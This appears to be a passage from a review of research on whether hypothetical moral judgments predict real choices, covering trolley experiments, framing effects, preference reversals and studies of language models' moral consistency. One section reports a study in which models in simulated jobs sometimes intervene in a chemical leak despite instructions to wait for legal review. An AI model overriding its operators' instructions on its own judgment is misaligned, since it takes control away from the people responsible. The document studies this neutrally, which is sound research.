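Plunkett and Greene (2019), in *Overlooked Evidence and a Misunderstanding of What Trolley Dilemmas Do Best*, analysed the data differently. The students had rated both the sacrifice and the refusal in each dilemma, so Plunkett and Greene subtracted one rating from the other. This difference predicted the real decision with an odds ratio of 1.56, just short of the usual threshold for significance. They found no evidence that the link was exactly zero, but no strong evidence for a link either. Bostyn and Roets reply that subtraction discards information, because someone who approves of both options gets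 the same score as someone who approves of neither. This criticism of the measure is fair, but it doesn't support the claim that there is no link.

Plunkett and Greene also deny that trolley dilemmas have to predict anyone's conduct. They think the dilemmas are most useful for revealing processes that nearly everyone shares, such as those that make pushing a man seem worse than pulling a lever. Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) argue in *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?* that few people ever face such a decision, but people constantly judge others who make hard choices, and hypothetical cases show how they do it. Bostyn and Roets largely agree with both defences, but neither defence helps a hospital predict a volunteer's decisions from the volunteer's answers.

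### The gap can go either way

Real stakes do not always make people more willing to sacrifice one for many, so researchers cannot adjust hypothetical answers on that assumption. Colman and colleagues describe their earlier experiment, in which a click would save five children in a Ugandan orphanage from losing a meal but make one other child lose a meal. Fewer people clicked when the meals were real than said they would in a hypothetical version.

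FeldmanHall, Mobbs and colleagues (2012), in *What we say and what we do*, tested how people choose between gaining money and sparing someone else pain. Each of 20 participants received £20 and could spend up to £1 in each of 20 rounds to weaken or prevent an electric shock to another person. They could keep whatever was left, multiplied by up to ten. They watched the shocks on a recorded video that they thought was live. Another 26 people read a description of the task and said what they would do.

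| Choice | Hypothetical | Real or apparently real |
|---|---|---|
| Redirect a shock from five mice to one | 66% | 84% |
| Redirect the loss of a meal from five children to one (British participants) | 91% | 80% |
| The same choice (Chinese participants) | 73% | 49% |
| Average share of the £20 kept | 8% | 63% |

In a separate survey of 88 people, 74% wrongly expected participants to keep less money when the shocks were real.

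The difference between 8% and 63% probably exaggerates the effect of real stakes, because the two groups had different options. The hypothetical group chose between spending the £20 to stop every shock and keeping the money. They kept £1.53 on average, which is consistent with two people keeping everything and the other 24 keeping nothing. Only the real task let people keep some of the money and spend the rest to help the other person, and they spent about 37p a round on average.

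In a second study, FeldmanHall and colleagues gave people increasingly detailed descriptions of the situation, and their hypothetical answers moved closer to real behaviour. Part of the gap therefore comes from how little information a short scenario contains, so more detailed questionnaires could narrow it.

Several differences between the mouse and meal experiments might explain why their results go in opposite directions. Bostyn and Roets note that nobody in the meal experiment saw a victim, the children were on another continent, and the children would have had no extra meals without the experiment. Colman and colleagues warn that decisions about pain may not generalise to other kinds of harm. No experiment has varied these features one at a time, so the cause remains unknown.

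### The same choice twice, with real shocks

In the strongest later test, *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys* (Bostyn, Gouwy and colleagues, 2025), 794 participants decided whether a real shock, painful but safe, would go to two people or to a third person instead. All three recipients were working with the experimenters. To redirect the shock, a participant had to walk up to the third person and press a button on that person's shoulder, as Bostyn explains in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*.

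This time, answers to hypothetical dilemmas predicted real choices. The published abstract says they did so "moderately", while Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest" and says the answers gave a rough sketch of what people would do. This result counts against treating the mouse experiment as proof that hypothetical and real choices are unrelated.

After watching the shocks, participants faced the same decision again, and about a third switched. Bostyn adds that a person's first decision did not help predict their second. Both statements would be true if, for example, 79% of people chose one option the first time and 79% chose that option the second time, regardless of their first choice, because 33% would then switch. A researcher who looked only at how many people switched might conclude that they were choosing at random.

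Their explanations suggest otherwise. Most of those who switched wanted to spread the pain fairly, and one said, "I consciously decided to do the opposite of what I had done before". The number of potential victims was the same both times, but some had already suffered by the second decision. A questionnaire that repeats a kidney case normally resets the story, so no one in it has already suffered from the first choice. In a real hospital, a doctor who decided against patient B last month may think B has a stronger claim now.

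Other evidence for a link is weaker. In Dickinson's *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas* (2026), a trolley destroyed other participants' $1 bonuses instead of killing people. The 301 participants had answered hypothetical trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier. Those who had always minimised deaths were 13 percentage points more likely to minimise lost bonuses every time. But that comparison includes cases with one empty track, where letting the trolley destroy bonuses suggests carelessness or spite more than a moral principle. With bonuses on both tracks, the difference was 7 points and could have been due to chance. About 87% of participants minimised the losses in all these cases, which left little variation to predict. Dickinson describes the results of the mouse experiments, which Bostyn and colleagues repeated in 2025, as mixed.

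### A model's principles and its choices

Gu, Wang and Han (2025), in *Alignment Revisited*, compared the general principles language models state with the choices the models make in particular cases. They call these choices "revealed preferences", a term from economics, but the cases were hypothetical, so the experiment measures the gap between stated principles and hypothetical choices and does not test conduct.

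The researchers wrote 23 general questions and ten paraphrases of each. The share of answers that favour a principle gives its stated probability, $P(A)$. They then asked about specific cases and calculated how far the share had moved:

$$D = |P(A \mid \text{cases}) - P(A)|.$$

If a model supports a principle in 9 of 11 general answers and follows it in 5 of 10 cases, $D$ is 0.82 − 0.50 = 0.32. These figures are the averages for the two models compared.

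| Type of question | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.0 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Moral dilemmas | 0.24 | 0.42 |
| Equality and fairness | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Returning favours and harms | 0.62 | 0.29 |
| All 23 questions | 0.37 | 0.36 |

The moral figures come from only four general questions and 24 cases, and the researchers did not measure how high a score noise alone would produce. With about six cases per question, a model that answered every prompt by coin toss would score about 0.20 on average by chance alone. GPT-4.1's 0.24 is therefore weak evidence of a gap, while Gemini's 0.42 is harder to explain by chance.

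Some of the gap may also be reasonable. GPT-4.1 agreed that it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five. It then chose to have a self-driving car swerve into one person to save five pedestrians, but not into two people to save five. Gu and colleagues count the second choice as a departure from the principle, but the general question was only about sacrificing one life. Someone could consistently hold that saving five people justifies killing one but not two. GPT-4.1's explanation, that swerving would harm people who were not otherwise at risk, was less coherent because it applies equally to swerving into one person.

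The researchers also calculate Kullback–Leibler divergence and interpret higher values as deeper changes in a model's internal reasoning. But they calculate it from the same shares of answers, so it adds no information about reasoning. It mostly gives more weight to shifts away from principles that nearly all the answers had favored. By their formula, a move from 50% to 74% scores 0.05, while a move of the same size from 100% to 76% scores 0.48.

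The comparison excludes Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which was also tested, because it stayed neutral on an average of 84% of the general questions. It did choose in specific cases. These behaviors are consistent, since a person can decide between two patients without endorsing a rule for all patients.

### From advice to action

People's moral judgments do not always match what they do. In another of their experiments with Ugandan meals, Colman and colleagues let participants save five children's meals either by clicking a switch or by dragging a photo of one child into the path of the threat. More people judged the action permissible with the switch than with the photo, but the shares who took it did not reliably differ. Each person's judgment of whether the action was right was still related to what that person did.

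For language models, the distinction depends on how people use them. A chatbot that recommends patient A leaves the decision to a doctor, whereas an agent with access to the hospital's software could assign the kidney itself. Gu and colleagues mention such agents as a reason for concern, but their prompts gave the models no actions to carry out, and neither did the experiments by Wasson and colleagues, Huang, or Sauter and Schirmer. None of these studies compares a model's verbal answer with what an agent or deployed service does in the same conflict, so they provide no direct evidence about whether stable answers predict a model's conduct.

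The insider-trading scenario in *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* came closer to conduct, and one model's behaviour in it depended heavily on the temperature. To compare what a model says with what it does, researchers would therefore need to use the same settings for both tasks and repeat each many times. For the kidney case, they could ask a model which patient should get the organ, then give it the same records and a working allocation tool in a fresh session. They would also need to check whether the model treats the second task as a test, just as Bostyn and colleagues asked their students whether they had believed the shocks were real.

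## What consistency and inconsistency show about preferences

Suppose the volunteer has answered the same kidney question many times, choosing A about half the time and B the other half. These reversals have more possible explanations than the two that the standard account of rational choice allows. On that account, as Hao and Lewis describe it, the volunteer either has no stable preferences or has failed to act on them rationally.

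### Four explanations of a changed answer

The volunteer may have a settled ranking but sometimes misread it. This explanation assumes very little, and it fits the kidney experiments well because people almost never changed their answer when one patient had a clearly better claim but wavered when the claims were close.

Other psychologists, including Paul Slovic, have argued that people often construct a preference when asked for it. On this view, the volunteer already believes that children and years of life both matter, but has not decided how to weigh one against the other until they have to choose. The wording of the question and the previous case can then influence that weighting.

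*Moral decision-making ‘on the fly’* (2025) defends a version of this idea for moral choices. In its first experiment, 130 people repeatedly chose which of two groups of hostages to save. The groups were always the same size, but pictures showed them as people standing inside the spots of two dice. Some participants learned from feedback that the "correct" group was the one with more spots, and others that it was the one with more people per spot. After the feedback stopped, they mostly kept following the rule they had learned. In a second experiment, following the learned rule sometimes meant saving fewer people, and in those cases participants preferred to save more people.

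The paper presents both results as signs that moral preferences are flexible. The second result looks more like evidence of a stable preference, because people still preferred to save more lives after the training. They followed the learned rule only when both options saved the same number of lives, and they may have seen it as the experimenter's scoring system rather than a moral rule.

Alternatively, as in the random utility model, the volunteer may hold several real values whose weights shift with the situation. The volunteer might give more weight to patient A's family after a morning with a friend's children, and more to B's time on the list after a long wait at a clinic, answering sincerely both times.

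Finally, a person or model may have no preference. This is most plausible for a particular pair, where the volunteer's moral views don't settle the choice between A and B but the form records an answer anyway. Some language models may lack a preference more generally. In the transitivity tests, changing the order of the options almost completely reversed Grok's ranking in two of the six blocks, so position decided most of its answers there.

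The four explanations make different predictions.

| Explanation | Close calls | Reversals that mostly go one way | Reconsideration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settled ranking, with errors | Answers vary most near a tie | Random errors alone would not cause them | Conflicts become rarer and the new answers last |
| Ranking constructed while answering | Answers vary most where the person has no ready rule | Common, because wording and order affect what comes to mind | Early answers can become precedents with lasting effects |
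| Several values with shifting weights | Answers vary where the values conflict | A reminder of one value shifts every case that involves it | The person may stand by both answers |
| No preference | Changes are unrelated to the patients' claims | They follow features such as position | New conflicts replace old ones |

The link between close calls and changed answers is therefore evidence against a complete lack of preferences, but it is consistent with all the other explanations.

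A sharper test would compare pairs with the same overall gap but different amounts of conflict. Suppose a volunteer's average weights are 0.5 points for each year of waiting and 0.1 for each year of life gained. In one pair, A has waited a year longer and the patients are otherwise alike. In another, A has waited five years longer, but B would gain 20 more years of life. A leads by 0.5 points in both pairs. If the weights are fixed and errors depend only on the gap, the volunteer should choose equally consistently on both pairs. If the weights shift, the second pair should be less stable, because raising the weight on a year of life from 0.1 to 0.13 points is enough to put B ahead.

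The closest evidence comes from *Moral Change or Noise?*, which predicted stability from several factors at once. People who used many features tended to give less stable answers, even after the analysis controlled for how close the two options in each pair were for that person. This could be because the weights they gave the features shifted, or because it is hard to combine eight features without making a mistake.

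### When a reversal is reasonable

In the attraction effect, a decoy draws choices towards the option that beats it. Howes, Warren and colleagues (2016) argue in *Why Contextual Preference Reversals Maximize Expected Value* that people with a settled ranking can still show this effect. If they calculate the value of each option imperfectly, a third option can give them information about the other two. Random errors alone don't seem to explain the effect, because they should change answers in both directions.

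In an extreme case, the strengths of three patients' claims are independent random draws between 0 and 100, and the volunteer cannot estimate any of them. A and B each have an expected strength of 50, so there is no reason to prefer either. If the volunteer then notices that A's claim is plainly stronger than C's, only three of the six possible rankings remain (A-B-C, A-C-B and B-A-C). A ranks above B in two of them, so the chance that A has a better claim than B rises from 1/2 to 2/3. This makes A the better choice, although neither patient has changed.

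The chooser in Howes and colleagues' model combines an error-prone estimate of each gamble's expected value with error-prone comparisons of single features, such as which gamble has the higher probability of winning. This model earned more than one that used only the estimates. It also reproduced the pattern of preference reversals in an earlier gambling experiment. Its predictions about options that people can see but cannot choose matched one earlier set of results and conflicted with others.

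This argument still applies when every fact about the patients is stated, because the volunteer is uncertain about their own calculation. But while A's advantage over C is some evidence that A has a strong claim if C joined the list by chance, it is no evidence if an experimenter designed C to be slightly worse than A, because the advantage was then guaranteed. The habit of treating such an advantage as evidence could therefore mislead people in an experiment, even though it works well in ordinary life.

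The argument also requires a true value that people can miscalculate. The hurricane plans have one if the aim is to save as many lives as possible on average, but a sheriff who weighs a robber's motive against the risk of another robbery may not be estimating any single quantity.

Farmer, Warren and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Expected Value on Attraction Effect Preference Reversals*, found that the attraction effect disappeared when the main options differed greatly in value. This fits Howes and colleagues' account, since a decoy should matter less when even a rough calculation gives a clear answer. The effect persisted when the difference was smaller, so the decoy sometimes led people to choose the worse option.

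Another way to test for a stable underlying value is to present the same decoy repeatedly. According to *Learning What to Want*, the decoy should keep reversing the same person's choice if value depends on which options are present, but not if extra options gradually reveal a stable value. The paper reports that existing evidence favours repeated reversals. This evidence does not rule out a stable value, however, because someone who forgot the first calculation and made a fresh one could also reverse each time.

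### Do framing effects make moral intuitions unreliable?

A change caused only by wording or order is harder to defend, and some philosophers have drawn a sceptical conclusion from such changes. A moral intuition, in this debate, is a moral belief that someone holds without inferring it from other beliefs. Demaree-Cotton (2014), in *Do Framing Effects Make Moral Intuitions Unreliable?*, sets out an argument that Walter Sinnott-Armstrong made in 2008. In outline, it runs:

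1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, those intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable in those circumstances.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances, and people ought to know this.
4. In those circumstances, therefore, moral intuitions are not justified without support from other beliefs.

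Demaree-Cotton accepts the first premise but objects that a framing effect may be too small to make an intuition unreliable. On her view, reliability depends on how likely it is that another frame would have produced the opposite belief, which she estimates from the gap between groups. In one experiment, people judged a seller who lied about a used car. Of those who first read about a stranger buying the car, 88% thought it worse to lie to a friend than to a stranger, compared with 66% of those who first read about a friend buying it. From this 22-point gap, she infers that 78% would have given the same answer in either order. Across the framing effects she collected, that share averaged about 80%. Demaree-Cotton considers the remaining 20% well short of the 45% chance of error that Sinnott-Armstrong had suggested is enough to defeat justification.

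The 80% figure, like other estimates from separate groups, is too high if some people would switch in the less common direction. The results for the car story are compatible with anywhere from 22% to 46% of people changing their answers.

Andow (2016), in *Reliable but not home free?*, adds that people can be consistently wrong, so consistency is not the same as reliability. If 20% of people would change their answer with the frame, and both frames are equally common, then at least 10% of all answers must be wrong, because one of each such person's two answers is wrong. A frame would have to change 90% of people's answers to guarantee the 45% error rate in Sinnott-Armstrong's example, so framing experiments alone are unlikely to prove that intuitions are that unreliable. They cannot prove that intuitions are reliable either, because the people whose answers stay the same may also be wrong.

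Demaree-Cotton also considers the worry that real situations contain several frames at once. If three frames each had an independent 20% chance of determining someone's answer, the chance that at least one did would be $1 - 0.8^3$, or 49%. She replies that nobody has measured how frames combine, and she expects framing to have less effect on strongly held everyday convictions than on the difficult dilemmas in these experiments.

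Andow argues that framing matters even if most verdicts would stay the same, because it changes how strong an intuition feels. Philosophers weigh intuitions against each other, so two people with the same intuitions can reach different theories if the strengths differ. He imagines a student whose class on climate justice always follows one on reproductive ethics. If that order weakens the student's intuitions about future generations, it could affect which arguments the student finds persuasive and what they later research.

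Andow's evidence does not clearly separate changes in strength from changes in verdict. In one experiment he cites, average ratings of the standard trolley case on a six-point scale were 4.08 in one order and 2.68 in the other. These averages are on opposite sides of the midpoint, so many people's verdicts probably differed. His general point still applies to close calls, where slightly weakening one consideration can reverse the choice.

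Some intuitions may be less vulnerable to framing. Dabbagh, in *Intuitions about moral relevance*, discusses a study in which framing did not affect people's intuitions about which features of a case are morally relevant. The volunteer could likewise be sure that children and waiting time both matter, but unsure how much each one does.

### What perfect consistency can hide

High consistency can be just as misleading. Someone who always gives the kidney to the first patient on the form will repeat every answer as long as the order stays the same. A language model run without randomness will also repeat its answers, whatever they depend on. A good test must therefore check both that answers change when they should and that they otherwise stay the same.

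*Moral Competence Before Moral Content* does both. The researchers, Libert, Prinzhorn and Henselmans, gave nine models three simulated jobs. In one, the model detects a chemical leak, but its instructions tell it to wait for legal review before intervening. The researchers did not prescribe a right answer to the basic dilemma. They checked four conditions:

- **Verdict stability:** rewording the story does not change how often the model acts.
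- **Monotonicity:** as one stake rises, such as the harm from the leak, the model may change its decision once but may not go back and forth.
- **Decisiveness:** the model nearly always makes the same decision in the same situation.
- **Pareto viability:** the model does not reject an option that everyone involved prefers and every relevant authority permits.

A model that always intervened would pass the tests for stability, monotonicity and decisiveness. It would fail only the test for Pareto viability, because in some versions of the story waiting is better for everyone.

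No model behaved coherently across all three jobs. Rewording alone changed a model's rate of acting by up to 99 percentage points, and success in one job did not predict success in another. Libert and colleagues suggest that alignment cannot yet meaningfully apply to agents built on language models. Three stories at one temperature are too little evidence for that conclusion, since a model may be coherent in some kinds of work and incoherent in others. Their decisiveness condition is also debatable, because a model that drew lots between two patients with equal claims would score badly, though many people consider a lottery fair.

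### Moral performance and moral competence

In a 2026 paper in *Nature*, Haas and colleagues distinguish moral performance from moral competence. A model performs well if it gives morally appropriate answers. It is competent if it gives them because of the considerations that make them appropriate. For example, one model might choose the patient who would benefit most because it has weighed the benefits, and another because its training text contained a similar case and its answer. The two models would perform equally well on that case.

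*Discerning What Matters* (2025) describes earlier work by Albrecht and colleagues in which language models reached "superhuman" scores on ethics datasets. The researchers could still reverse the models' verdicts by rewording a case without changing its moral content.

A model's explanation is not enough to establish whether the model is competent. Haas and colleagues call this the facsimile problem. *Measuring AI Accountability Through Argumentation Analysis* (2026) explains that nothing in a language model's design guarantees that the process behind an answer resembles the moral reasoning the answer seems to express. The paper proposes challenging each step of a model's argument, on the expectation that an imitation of reasoning will fail under questioning.

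Haas and colleagues recommend testing models on cases they are unlikely to have seen, changing some details that matter morally and others that don't. Joshua May, a co-author, discussed the approach with UAB Reporter (2026), a university news site. Lying to a spouse may be acceptable when planning a surprise party, but the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should respond to the first kind of change and ignore the second. May does not think current systems are morally competent, though he thinks future ones might be.

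Wasson and colleagues tested one part of competence, the ability to weigh wrongs against each other. Stable cycles in a model's choices are evidence that it is not weighing wrongs on a single scale, but a transitive ranking is not enough to show that it is. A model that ranked patients alphabetically would be transitive without considering anything moral. Transitivity is also required only for this kind of competence, since someone can follow a rule against killing without ranking different killings.

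A competent model may also need more than one ranking. Haas and colleagues argue that a model with many users should be able to work with several sets of moral commitments. Wasson and colleagues suggest that a mixture of rankings could represent this, though a single ranking may be better when a hospital has a fixed protocol.

### Which of two answers should count?

If the volunteer chooses A on Monday and B on Friday, a developer training an allocation system on those choices has to decide whether the system should follow the earlier answer, the later one, an average or neither. *Moral Change or Noise?* argues that the right option depends on why the answer changed.

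Suppose two volunteers each answer the same question ten times. The table shows how strongly a system would favour option A if it averaged the answers, and how strongly it would favour A if it instead gave each answer half the weight of the next one.

| Answers, oldest first | Simple average | More weight on recent answers |
|---|---|---|
| A A A A A B B B B B | 50% | 3% |
| A B B A B A A B B A | 50% | 60% |

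The first volunteer seems to have changed their mind, so a simple average wrongly makes them look undecided. Giving more weight to recent answers works better. The second volunteer seems to be wavering, so the same method responds to noise. If their last answer had been B, the weighted figure would have fallen from 60% to 10%.

Even a clear trend can have more than one explanation. People who came to rely more on their favourite feature may have been working out what they valued, in which case their later answers should count, or they may have been getting tired, in which case their earlier answers are better evidence. Other people kept using many features and changed their answers often. They may not have formed a view yet, which would be a reason to ask them more questions. Or they may think that such a serious decision requires weighing many things, in which case the system could follow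 their current preferences and point out the conflicts.

*Easier comparison of bets in evaluation does not reduce classical preference reversals* describes a similar problem for someone who allocates resources according to other people's stated preferences. If choosing and pricing produce different orderings, that person has to work out which one is relevant to the allocation. When the only difference is which patient came first on the form, there is no moral reason to prefer either answer. The developer should ask in both orders to measure the effect of position before inferring anything about the volunteer's values.

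Choices alone often don't show why an answer changed, so *Moral Change or Noise?* recommends collecting people's reasons too. A developer could show the volunteer both answers and ask which one they stand by and why. People may give a tidy explanation just to look consistent, so it would help to ask again later. If the volunteer says the two patients have equal claims, the system should treat them as tied.
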